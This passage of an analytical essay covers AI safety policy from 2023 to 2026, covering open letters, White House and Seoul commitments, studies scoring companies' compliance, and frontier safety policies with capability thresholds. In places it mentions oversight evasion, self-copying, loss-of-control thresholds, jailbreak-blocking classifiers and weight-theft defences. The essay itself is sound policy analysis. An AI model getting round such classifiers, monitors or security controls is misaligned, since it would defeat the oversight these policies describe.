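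The AI Act is the weakest example of the warnings influencing governments. Von der Leyen had promised legislation before she took office in 2019, and the statement gave her one more argument for a law that was nearly finished. Members of the European Parliament amended the bill after ChatGPT appeared, but ChatGPT alone is enough to explain why they wanted rules for such models.

Lobbying is harder to separate from the statement, since the same people did both. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei met Sunak on 24 May and signed the statement on 30 May. Guterres mentioned in June that Altman had also met the UN's senior managers. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the British institute to the Downing Street meeting, not the statement. Non-profits worried about advanced AI were also pressing governments, and Leicht's *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*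 (2024) describes how much work they put in once they saw an opportunity. A few politicians were already persuaded. Heaven's *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* reports that Ted Lieu, a California congressman, and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, signed the statement themselves.

There is a stronger case that the warnings together changed the content of British policy. A minister who had only seen ChatGPT at work might well have worried about fraud or cheating in exams. Loss of control is a much less obvious thing to put in an institute's remit, so someone had to suggest it. Ian Hogarth, the investor who chaired the taskforce and then the institute, had warned in the *Financial Times* in April that a race to "God-like AI" could destroy the human race. *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) analyses the ideas in British policy and reaches a similar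 conclusion, that Britain changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis and the framing of AI as a threat to humanity.

Cheung's explanation covers the whole wave of alarm in late 2022 and early 2023, so crediting one sentence published at the end of May would be a stretch. The statement itself probably contributed less. It gave politicians a respectable authority to quote for a fear that had recently sounded eccentric, and Sunak used it that way.

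### Counts of warnings in the news, and polls

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examined 5,846 articles that mention AI, from 18 popular English-language news sites, covering the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months after. A program labelled each of the 49,120 sentences about AI by the kind of situation it described, such as a warning or a risk. The number of articles per month rose from 132 to 842. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and labels for warnings became three times as common relative to the rest.

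Two people then read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other in 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase came from sentences about particular abuses such as fraud. The share about broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's.

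These changes are large, but they are weak evidence about the effect of the open letters. The last articles date from 31 May 2023, one day after the extinction statement. The March letter falls within the later period, but its effect is hard to separate from that of everything else that followed ChatGPT, and Ryazanov and his colleagues make no claim about causes. A weekly count of references to extinction in parliamentary debates before and after 22 March and 30 May would be a much better test.

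Sweden is a rough comparison because Swedes had the same chatbot and could read the same letters. Bruinsma and colleagues searched the Swedish press for opinion pieces on AI published from 2000 to 25 October 2023 and found 74 that were actually about it. Three researchers read them and recorded whether the main argument concerned a present risk, a hypothetical or existential risk, or no risk.

Only 11 of the 74 pieces dealt with long-term risk, compared with 31 on short-term risk, and the number on short-term risk grew faster after ChatGPT's release. Academics wrote most of the 11, and politicians wrote none. One of the 11, which accused the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette, appeared on 18 February 2023, more than a month before the pause letter. The sample is small and doesn't cover what ministers discussed in private, but it suggests that ChatGPT and the letters were not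 enough by themselves to make politicians talk about extinction. In Britain the prime minister chose to talk about it, and University of Nottingham research on the British press ends with a headline in *The Times* about a "Sunak summit to rein in 'existential' AI risk".

The public was also becoming more worried. In Pew Research Center polls, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. The warnings may not fully explain this rise, because the question didn't mention extinction and ChatGPT was spreading when both letters appeared. But politicians who spoke about AI risk in autumn 2023 had a more receptive audience than a year earlier.

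### The reversal of 2025

The subject stayed on government agendas for a while. In 2024 a bipartisan group of four US senators called for an assessment of how likely artificial general intelligence was and how large its risks would be, as quoted in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024). At the next summit, held in Seoul that May, 16 companies made safety promises. The summit also added innovation to its agenda, which *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) treats as an early sign of what followed.

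Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and soon replaced it with one on "removing barriers to American leadership in AI". Neither issuing nor revoking an executive order requires a vote in Congress, so both presidents could act quickly. In February France hosted the third summit in the series, which it named the AI Action Summit and which emphasised opportunity and investment. According to *AI Policy Tuesday*, the announcement of a talk on the politics of AI, the summit cast the concerns of Bletchley as "science fiction". On 14 February the British institute became the AI Security Institute, according to a note on its *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*. Its American counterpart dropped "safety" from its name in June.

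This happened because governments had come to see AI more as a source of growth and national strength, and voters' concern was not strong or specific enough to stop them. Trump's election doesn't explain all of it, since Leicht had written in December 2024, before the inauguration, that the window had been too small for the ambitions of those who tried to use it. Public opinion doesn't explain it either, because worry had hardly fallen, and Pew's figure was still 50% in June 2025.

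The AI Act, which became law in 2024, survived, and so did the *International AI Safety Report*, which began at Bletchley. Keir Starmer, who succeeded Sunak as prime minister in July 2024, kept the British institute going under its new name. By May 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also advising him on AI, according to The Star.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) recommends giving such institutes formal powers to respond in a crisis, beyond advising and monitoring. In 2025 neither the British institute nor the American one could compel a company to hand over a model before release, so both depended on the companies' promises.

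## 2023 to 2025: promises made to governments and how they were kept

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments that the Biden administration had negotiated with them. Eight more companies signed that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple signed in July 2024.

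### The White House commitments

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) is short and fairly general. In it, the companies promised to have internal and external red teams attack their models, and to share information about dangers with each other and with governments. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal staff, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. Finally, they agreed to label AI-generated images and audio, publish reports on their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and build AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

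The promise on red-teaming is the most detailed. It lists the subjects that testers must cover, including help with weapons, cyberattacks and a model's ability to copy itself. That last subject is the closest the text comes to loss of control. But the companies also promised to "protect children" and "advance privacy" without describing what would count as doing so. Some of the commitments involve outside oversight, but PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) pointed out on the day they were announced that nobody had settled who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

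The July version also applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company that stayed slightly behind its rivals could have kept releasing models without having to test them. In September the administration changed the threshold to cover models more powerful than the company's own best one.

A bigger gap is that none of the eight promises specifies what a company must do if a test goes badly. A company could find a dangerous ability, publish the finding and release the model anyway, and it would be hard to show that it had broken a promise. The White House called the commitments a first step towards binding rules, and the companies meant to keep them until such rules took effect. The commitments remained in place after Trump revoked Biden's executive order in 2025.

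### The Seoul promise not to build

At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, 16 companies made promises that went much further, at least on paper. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists them. They included all seven companies from the first White House group, Musk's xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

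Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (full text in AGORA, 2024), each company promises to set thresholds at which a severe risk from a model would be intolerable unless reduced, and to test how close its models come to them. If a model reaches a threshold, the company adds safeguards and continues only if it estimates that the remaining risk is below the threshold. If no safeguard can bring the risk below the threshold, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

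This is an if-then commitment. It covers development as well as release, so it could in principle require a company to abandon a training run. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models, but said it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

The agreement is weak because the same company sets the threshold, runs the tests and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. It consults its government and assesses risk before and during training only "as appropriate". It may also change its approach if it publicly explains why. A company about to cross its own threshold could therefore raise the threshold, publish its reasons and still comply with the wording of the agreement. The signatories accepted that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but they didn't say who should be able to do this.

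The promise not to develop a model is especially hard to check, because outsiders rarely know what a company is training. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) lists what a company would have to disclose about a training run, including the expected dates, the amount of computation, the location and ownership of the chips, the expected capability level, and how the company will monitor whether the model reaches a threshold during training. Much of this is commercially sensitive, and the Seoul text lets companies withhold sensitive information from the public if disclosure would do disproportionate harm.

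### Who published the promised policy

One easily checked Seoul promise was that each company would publish a safety policy covering severe risks before the next summit, which took place in France in February 2025.

METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, knew of three detailed frontier AI safety policies after the Seoul summit, according to an early edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The March 2025 edition covers twelve, including one from xAI that was still a draft and was dated more than a week after the Paris summit.

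By then four companies had joined the original 16, making 20 signatories. The twelve with policies were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu (now Z.ai). IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a policy for AI that runs on its devices. Ten of the original 16 had published a policy, although xAI's draft had missed the deadline. The total was still twelve in December 2025, and Mistral and Z.ai still had no policy in mid-2026, two years after they signed.

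The rise from three policies to twelve in less than a year is some of the better evidence that a promise to governments changed what companies did. Some companies might have written a policy anyway, but a public deadline probably made them do it sooner. But publishing a document takes little effort, and a company can meet the deadline with a policy that would never require it to stop anything.

### Scoring the White House commitments

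Compliance with the White House commitments cannot be counted as simply. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, wrote 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase from the commitments. A company got one point for a question if its own public documents showed that it had done what the phrase described, and zero otherwise. To get the point for whether it "empowers" its trust and safety team, for example, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

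Wang and colleagues used documents available by the end of 2024 and excluded leaks and journalism, so each company controlled the evidence about itself. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question, then settled disagreements with the rest of the group. Their initial scores matched for 75.6% of the combinations. That is not very high for yes-or-no questions, since two people guessing at random would agree on about half. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreement mostly to the wording of the commitments.

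The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, the last company to sign, scored lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Scores also varied widely by promise.

| Promise | Questions | Average score |
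|---|---|---|
| Label AI-made pictures and sound | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Share information about dangers | 4 | 53% |
| Red-team models | 3 | 35% |
| Use AI for society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

The top score is inflated because half of the companies made no models that produce pictures or sound and got full marks automatically. Anthropic earned four of its 24 points this way.

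The paper gives two different average scores for protecting model weights, only because the defence-software firm Palantir has full marks in the tables and zero in the text. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero. If the scores reflect what the companies do, this is a serious weakness, because someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

Companies also did badly on other questions that matter for catastrophic risk. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red teams covered every subject on the White House list. They were also the only two with a lasting arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

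A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate evidence, which doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Except for public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish proof, and they have good reasons not to describe in detail how they guard their model weights. Points can also be misleading. Meta got one for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Each question counts equally, so a company gets as much credit for a training course for workers as for a programme to catch insiders who might steal a model.

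The scores also do not measure whether the commitments changed anything, because a company that already ran red teams in 2022 would get the same point as one that started because of its promise. Wang and colleagues mention an earlier inquiry by the journalist Melissa Heikkilä, who asked the first seven signatories what they had done and got answers from six. She too found more progress on red-teaming and watermarks than on sharing information, but she also relied on the companies' own accounts.

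### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 pause letter, published its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. The index uses a panel to judge how good nine companies' safety practices are, which is hard to do with yes-or-no questions.

The institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents. It also sent the companies a survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and safety frameworks. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and not every expert graded every area. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them.

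Anthropic had the highest average, 2.66, a C+. But that average includes a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for "existential safety", meaning preparation for systems that match or exceed human abilities. No company scored above a D+ in that area, and six failed.

The table combines the three exercises. A dash means the company did not sign or the panel did not grade it. Two White House scores differ between the study's text and its tables.

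| Company | White House promises, end of 2024 | Seoul policy, December 2025 | Index grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes | C+ |
| Google | 77% | Yes | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | Yes | – |
| Amazon | 67% | Yes | – |
| Meta | 67% | Yes | D+ |
| IBM | 53% | In part | – |
| Nvidia | 50% | Yes | – |
| Salesforce | 50% | – | – |
| Palantir | 37% or 47% | – | – |
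| Cohere | 43% | Yes | – |
| Scale AI | 37% or 40% | – | – |
| Adobe | 37% | – | – |
| Inflection | 37% | No | – |
| Stability AI | 37% | – | – |
| Apple | 13% | – | – |
| xAI | – | Yes | F |
| Z.ai | – | No | D- |
| Mistral | – | No | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- |
| DeepSeek | – | – | F |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead in both sets of scores, partly because both methods reward companies that publish a lot. The institute admits that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume official reports are true. In December, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the previous edition, which also found a gap between promises and practice.

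The newer edition adds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

Readers have good reason to treat the grades with caution. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns customers that the grades do not certify how safely any particular model performs. One panel member called the area on current harms, which relies heavily on benchmarks, "not a fully representative assessment". Because the panelists chose their own weightings, another seven experts could also read the same evidence and rank the companies differently.

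The institute isn't neutral either. It campaigns on these risks, and its indicators include whether a company has endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it would be safe, and whether the company answered the institute's survey. Two panel members, Stuart Russell and David Krueger, had helped with the warning statements of 2023. This doesn't make the evidence wrong, and the institute publishes all of it, so a sceptical reader can ignore the letter grades and use the evidence.

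### One promise scored: outside testing at Google

In July 2023 Google promised to red-team every major release of a model within scope, drawing on "independent domain experts."

To score Google, Wang and colleagues examined Gemini, its flagship model. Google had signed the July version of the commitments, which called for outside testing only of models more powerful than any already released. Google could have argued that Gemini didn't meet that condition, but the researchers treated it as covered anyway.

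To get the point, a company had to distinguish outside red-teaming from its own, describe what the outsiders did, and show that the exercise was structured. A standing reward for reporting bugs was not enough.

Google had taken part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge along with other developers, and its technical report on Gemini described "unstructured red teaming" by a few independent groups. Wang and colleagues gave Google the point.

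Giving Google credit here was generous, because Google itself described the groups' work as unstructured, and one event can't show that outsiders tested every major release. IBM had hired another company to attack its models but got no credit because it did not explain how the tests worked. Google lost points on two related questions. Its red-teaming did not cover every listed risk, since it left out the effects of connecting a model to other systems and tools, and it mentioned three kinds of outside testing without publishing the results.

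By mid-2026 Google would have deserved the point for outside testing, which it had earlier received without deserving it. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it named three outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, whose work covered weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. Google told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access lasted between two and three weeks, and that testers used versions without the safety filters relevant to their subject.

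A stricter scorer would still question Google's testing, because Google pays the testers, writes the public summary of their findings and has the final say over it. Google says the payment doesn't depend on their conclusions. It did not say whether the tests ended before its own staff began using the model widely, which matters because internal use carries its own risk of loss of control. OpenAI admitted that the tests of GPT-5.5 ended after wide internal use had begun, while Meta said that those of its model Muse Spark ended before.

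Google seems to have kept its promise, as far as an outsider can tell from Google's own account. The promise doesn't provide a standard for judging whether the testing was good enough.

### What makes a promise checkable

A promise is checkable if someone who does not trust the company can find out whether the company has broken it. To be checkable, a promise has to name a specific action, the models it covers, and a date or event by which the company must act. The company also has to agree beforehand on what evidence would count, and let someone it doesn't control see that evidence and report publicly whether the company kept its promise.

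Wang and colleagues similarly recommend that governments seek precise wording, promises that fit each company's business, and a public report, perhaps six months after signing, on what each company has done. They also praise a web page on which Anthropic lists its promises beside the actions it has taken to keep them.

The Seoul deadline meets these conditions, because anyone can look for a document on a website, but the promise not to develop or deploy a dangerous model does not meet them yet. To make that promise checkable, a company would have to state its threshold in measurable terms before training, give an outside assessor the test results, and announce any change to the threshold before a model reached it. The institute's panel found that companies rarely expressed thresholds in numbers. None of the nine companies reported an independent review of its safety tests for the flagship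 models the panel examined.

An Illinois law, SB 315, is one model for such checking. From 2028, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year, give the auditor unredacted documents and publish a redacted copy of the report. They may not tie the auditor's pay to the result. A company could voluntarily accept the same terms now. The audit would check whether a company follows its own policy, so a company with a lax policy could pass easily.

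Companies have a reason to prefer vague promises, since critics can catch them breaking precise ones. Governments have a reason to accept vague promises, because they make it easier to announce a long list of signatories. As a result, the Seoul commitments set an exact deadline for publishing a policy, which required little of the companies, but much looser terms for the promise that could one day require them to give up a model. Governments were still collecting voluntary promises in 2026, with the White House Accord and the Paris Call.

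## 2023 to 2025: company policies that promise to stop at set thresholds

Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, eight months before 16 companies promised in Seoul to write such policies. METR had proposed the idea earlier in 2023 and advised on the text. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to make them safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, calls this promise perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

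### How the first policy worked

Anthropic modelled its scheme on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Level 1 covers systems that obviously can't cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. Level 2 covers models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are not yet much use to an attacker. Anthropic put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at level 2.

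A model reaches level 3 if it substantially increases the risk that someone will deliberately cause a catastrophe, compared with using search engines and textbooks. It also reaches level 3 if it completes half of a set of tasks that test whether it could begin to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic promised to define level 4 before training a level 3 model.

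Before training a Level 3 model any further, Anthropic must protect its weights well enough that criminals and terrorists are unlikely to steal them. No one, including Anthropic's own staff, may use the model until experts have tried hard to get it to help cause a catastrophe and failed.

Anthropic used a measure called effective compute to decide when to test. This is roughly the computing power it would take to train an equally capable model if training methods had not improved. Anthropic would test for the next level each time effective compute grew fourfold, even during a training run, and also every three months to catch improvements made after training.

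A company that tests its models only at intervals can overshoot a threshold between tests. Anthropic therefore wanted to set the warning level in its tests at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected danger. A model just below the warning level could then grow fourfold in effective compute before its next test and still be at only two-thirds of the dangerous level.

If the test gave a warning and the next level's security measures were ready, training could continue. Otherwise Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If the test was too sensitive, the company would write a better one, update the policy and resume. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay stopped until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already passed the level, Anthropic would lock down the weights immediately, and its chief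 executive and head of information security, among others, would decide whether to delete them.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Customers would keep using its existing models during a pause, so the company would still have income, at least at first.

### One threshold from start to finish: Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first used its level 3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. By then, version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had replaced the original.

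A model crosses the relevant threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. Anthropic compares what these people could achieve with the model to what they could achieve with the online resources available in 2023, assuming they have money and up to a year.

Nobody can test this directly, so Anthropic used indirect tests. In one trial, described in the system card (the technical report published with a model), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic had estimated that the risk would remain acceptable if Claude multiplied people's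 scores by 2.8 or less, and that multiplying them by 5 or more would mean significant additional risk.

The control group scored 25% on average and the group using Opus 4 scored 63%, 2.53 times as high. People using Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, scored 42%. Every participant made critical errors.

Anthropic also had the models attempt long tasks related to acquiring a virus, and asked Deloitte's biosecurity specialists to question the models over three days. The table compares the results with the thresholds Anthropic had set.

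| Test | Anthropic's lines | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, compared with the control group | 2.8 times or less is acceptable; 5 times or more is a significant added risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| First virus task | Below 50% rules out level 3; above 80% points to level 3 | 83% | 55% |
| Second virus task | Below 50% rules out level 3; above 80% points to level 3 | 72% | 63.5% |
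| Questioning by specialists | None | Substantially more risk in some steps | Some improvement, but not enough to increase harm |

Opus 4 scored in the acceptable range in the planning trial but above the upper line on the first virus task. Anthropic decided that it could not rule out level 3. Its policy requires it to treat a model as dangerous unless it can show that the model is well below the threshold, so it had to apply level 3 safeguards. Sonnet 4 scored between the lines on both virus tasks, but Anthropic concluded from the evidence as a whole that level 2 safeguards were sufficient.

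Anthropic then had to add the safeguards. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes classifiers, separate AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers in real time and block help with biological weapons. The company also paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past the safeguards. To protect the weights, it required two people to authorise access and limited how fast data could leave its systems. Because the weights are very large files, this limit would make them slow to copy and give security staff a better chance of noticing a theft.

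Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, made the final decision on whether a product was safe to sell. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults, but the policy did not require either body's consent.

Anthropic did not have to pause. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company had anticipated this when it released its previous model, and had prepared the safeguards before it knew whether it would need them. It called the activation precautionary and reserved the right to reverse it. More than a year later, Anthropic was still applying level 3 protections, by then to Claude Opus 5.

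This is good evidence that an if-then commitment can change what a company does. The classifiers use computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions, so Anthropic had commercial reasons not to use them. In a review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) credits it with pushing the company to develop them. But the company could meet the requirements at what it calls reasonable cost, so the case is little evidence of what would happen if the safeguards did not exist and the company could comply only by stopping.

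Version 2.2 did cover that situation. Anthropic could first use temporary measures, such as switching to a weaker model for questions about biology, if they gave the same assurance. If those were not good enough, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause training any equally capable model until security was adequate. Anthropic expected that it would rarely have to withdraw a model or delete weights.

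### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI followed with its own policy in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. The table compares the versions in force in mid-2026, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Each has a lower and an upper kind of threshold, which OpenAI calls High and Critical, and Google DeepMind calls Tracked and Critical.

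| | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI that speeds up AI research or evades oversight |
| Lower threshold for weapons | The model helps a novice create a known biological or chemical threat | The model helps people with modest resources enough to risk significant but not severe harm |
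| Upper threshold for weapons | The model helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help | The model helps people with modest resources enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale |
| Thresholds for AI research | High: as useful as giving every researcher a mid-career engineer. Critical: fully automated research, shown for example by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Critical: AI progress becomes substantially faster than in the past, or the model can replace any Google team working on AI capabilities at similar cost |
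| Internal use | At High in cyberattacks, large-scale internal use requires safeguards against harm by the model itself. At Critical, every category requires safeguards during development | High-risk internal use requires safeguards if the model reaches a threshold for AI research or evading oversight. The misuse thresholds require no extra safeguards for internal use |
| Who decides | A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends, OpenAI's leadership decides and a board committee oversees | An "appropriate governance function", which the policy does not name |
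| What triggers a halt | Reaching Critical: OpenAI halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards | No explicit promise to halt. Release requires an acceptable remaining risk, and further development requires adequate security |

OpenAI makes the clearer promise to stop, but it applies only at the Critical level. The halt lasts until OpenAI has "specified" the right safeguards, which is easier than building them, though the policy elsewhere requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk while OpenAI develops a Critical model. Google DeepMind never explicitly promises a halt. Readers can infer one, because a model with inadequate security would not qualify for further development, but the company can also count its security as adequate if it matches what others use for similar models.

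OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies require relatively little when the companies use a model to speed up their own research. When a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement, the only listed requirement is better security, which stops outsiders from stealing the model but doesn't slow down the research or make it easier to supervise. Google DeepMind's policy is stricter because it requires a review before high-risk internal use. But it does not make such safeguards a condition of further development, and it promises a full assessment only before a model's first external release, when staff may already have been using it for some time.

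The companies also disagree about which dangers belong in such a policy. OpenAI removed persuasion from its policy in April 2025, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). OpenAI said persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and needed solutions across society. Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation, although it calls the threshold exploratory.

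Outside readers found both policies loose. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, welcomes the attention to harm a model could cause during internal use, but objects that OpenAI doesn't say how sure it must be that its safeguards work. It concludes that the policy "isn't much of a commitment". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the latest version, calls it an improvement overall but finds the new governance section thin. That seems fair, because the section fills less than half a page and doesn't identify anyone who could refuse a release.

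### Thresholds that are hard to measure

An if-then commitment depends on someone noticing that its condition has been met. Anthropic's planning trial shows how difficult this can be. *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment*, a commentary on the release of Opus 4, points out that the trial's upper threshold, five times the control group's 25%, would be 125%. No model could have reached it, however dangerous. The commentary quotes a reply, apparently from Anthropic, acknowledging that the measure is "a bit weird in the way it caps out" and adding that the company uses several others.

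The groups were also small. Anthropic reports a score of 25% for the control group and 63% for the group with Opus 4, each give or take 13 points. At the extremes of those ranges, the model's help could have multiplied people's scores by as little as 1.3 or as much as 6.3. Both of Anthropic's thresholds fall between those two figures.

Anthropic acknowledges that written trials are a much weaker test than real attempts to make a weapon, which also depend on laboratory skill, materials and persistence. It also says it isn't sure how its results translate to the real world. Ho and Berg (2025) addressed this question in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a few weeks after the release. Anthropic had at least run a trial with people. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists none for the other six companies it covers, which include OpenAI and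 Google DeepMind.

In its 2026 review, Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. Better tests take longer. The company supported a large study in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out before such studies could finish. Anthropic concludes that fixed capability levels turned out "far more ambiguous" than it had expected.

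The threshold for automating AI research is no easier to judge. Version 2.2 set one at the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. In February 2026, on its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that the judgement was becoming harder and was "more subjective than we would like". OpenAI had similar trouble with its threshold for cyberattack capabilities. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) said that the company could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level.

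Treating an uncertain case as if the model had crossed the threshold is sensible, and it worked for Opus 4. This is much harder when the safeguards are very expensive or nobody knows how to build them, because the same uncertainty would then require a pause. The people judging the evidence would have a strong incentive to find that the model was still below the threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes this incentive under the old policy as one of Anthropic's own reasons for later rewriting it, since a company that avoids declaring that it has reached a threshold could mislead everyone else about the danger.

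### Late tests and revised texts

In October 2024, after a year under its first policy, Anthropic published a list of the ways it had fallen short. It had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some of the tests could have underestimated the model's abilities because they left out basic ways to improve its performance, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. In one area, the tests had not been designed to show that the model was a safe distance from the threshold. The company had also replaced its tests of autonomous ability without first updating the policy, although the text arguably required that.

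Anthropic judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk, and three days hardly matter. The weaker tests are more serious, because the scheme relies on finding a dangerous ability before an attacker does. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the list, since outsiders could not have discovered most of it.

The company responded partly by loosening the rules. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that the shorter deadline had forced its teams to rush. It dropped the sixfold safety margin because nobody could yet measure it reliably. It also downgraded the threshold for a model that might copy itself. Reaching that threshold would now lead to more tests and faster preparation but no longer automatically require level 3 safeguards.

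Anthropic revised its policy twice more shortly before releasing Opus 4. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define each new level before developing models at the level below, arguing that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups. The same revision added a higher threshold for weapons, but Anthropic had not yet worked out the level 4 safeguards that this threshold would require. It therefore released its first level 3 model without the preparation it had promised in 2023.

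The other revision took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month Anthropic released the model. Level 3 security no longer had to protect the weights from "sophisticated" insiders, meaning employees who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights, or from insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic said the dangers behind level 3 did not warrant protection against either group. That may be right, but the company relaxed the standard just before it had to meet it. One critic responded to the release with a post titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*.

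A company can have good reasons to revise its policy. Anthropic wrote the first version of its policy before the models it was meant to govern existed, and compared the process to "building the airplane while flying it". Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* lists four versions of its own policy in less than two years. When a company makes a change and who has to agree to it matter more than the fact that it made one. Anthropic's board had to approve each revision after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company published a log of the changes, but nobody outside the company could refuse one.

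### When a rival is less careful

The policies differ on what a company may do when a competitor offers the same capability without the safeguards. Anthropic's position on this changed a good deal in the second version of its policy.

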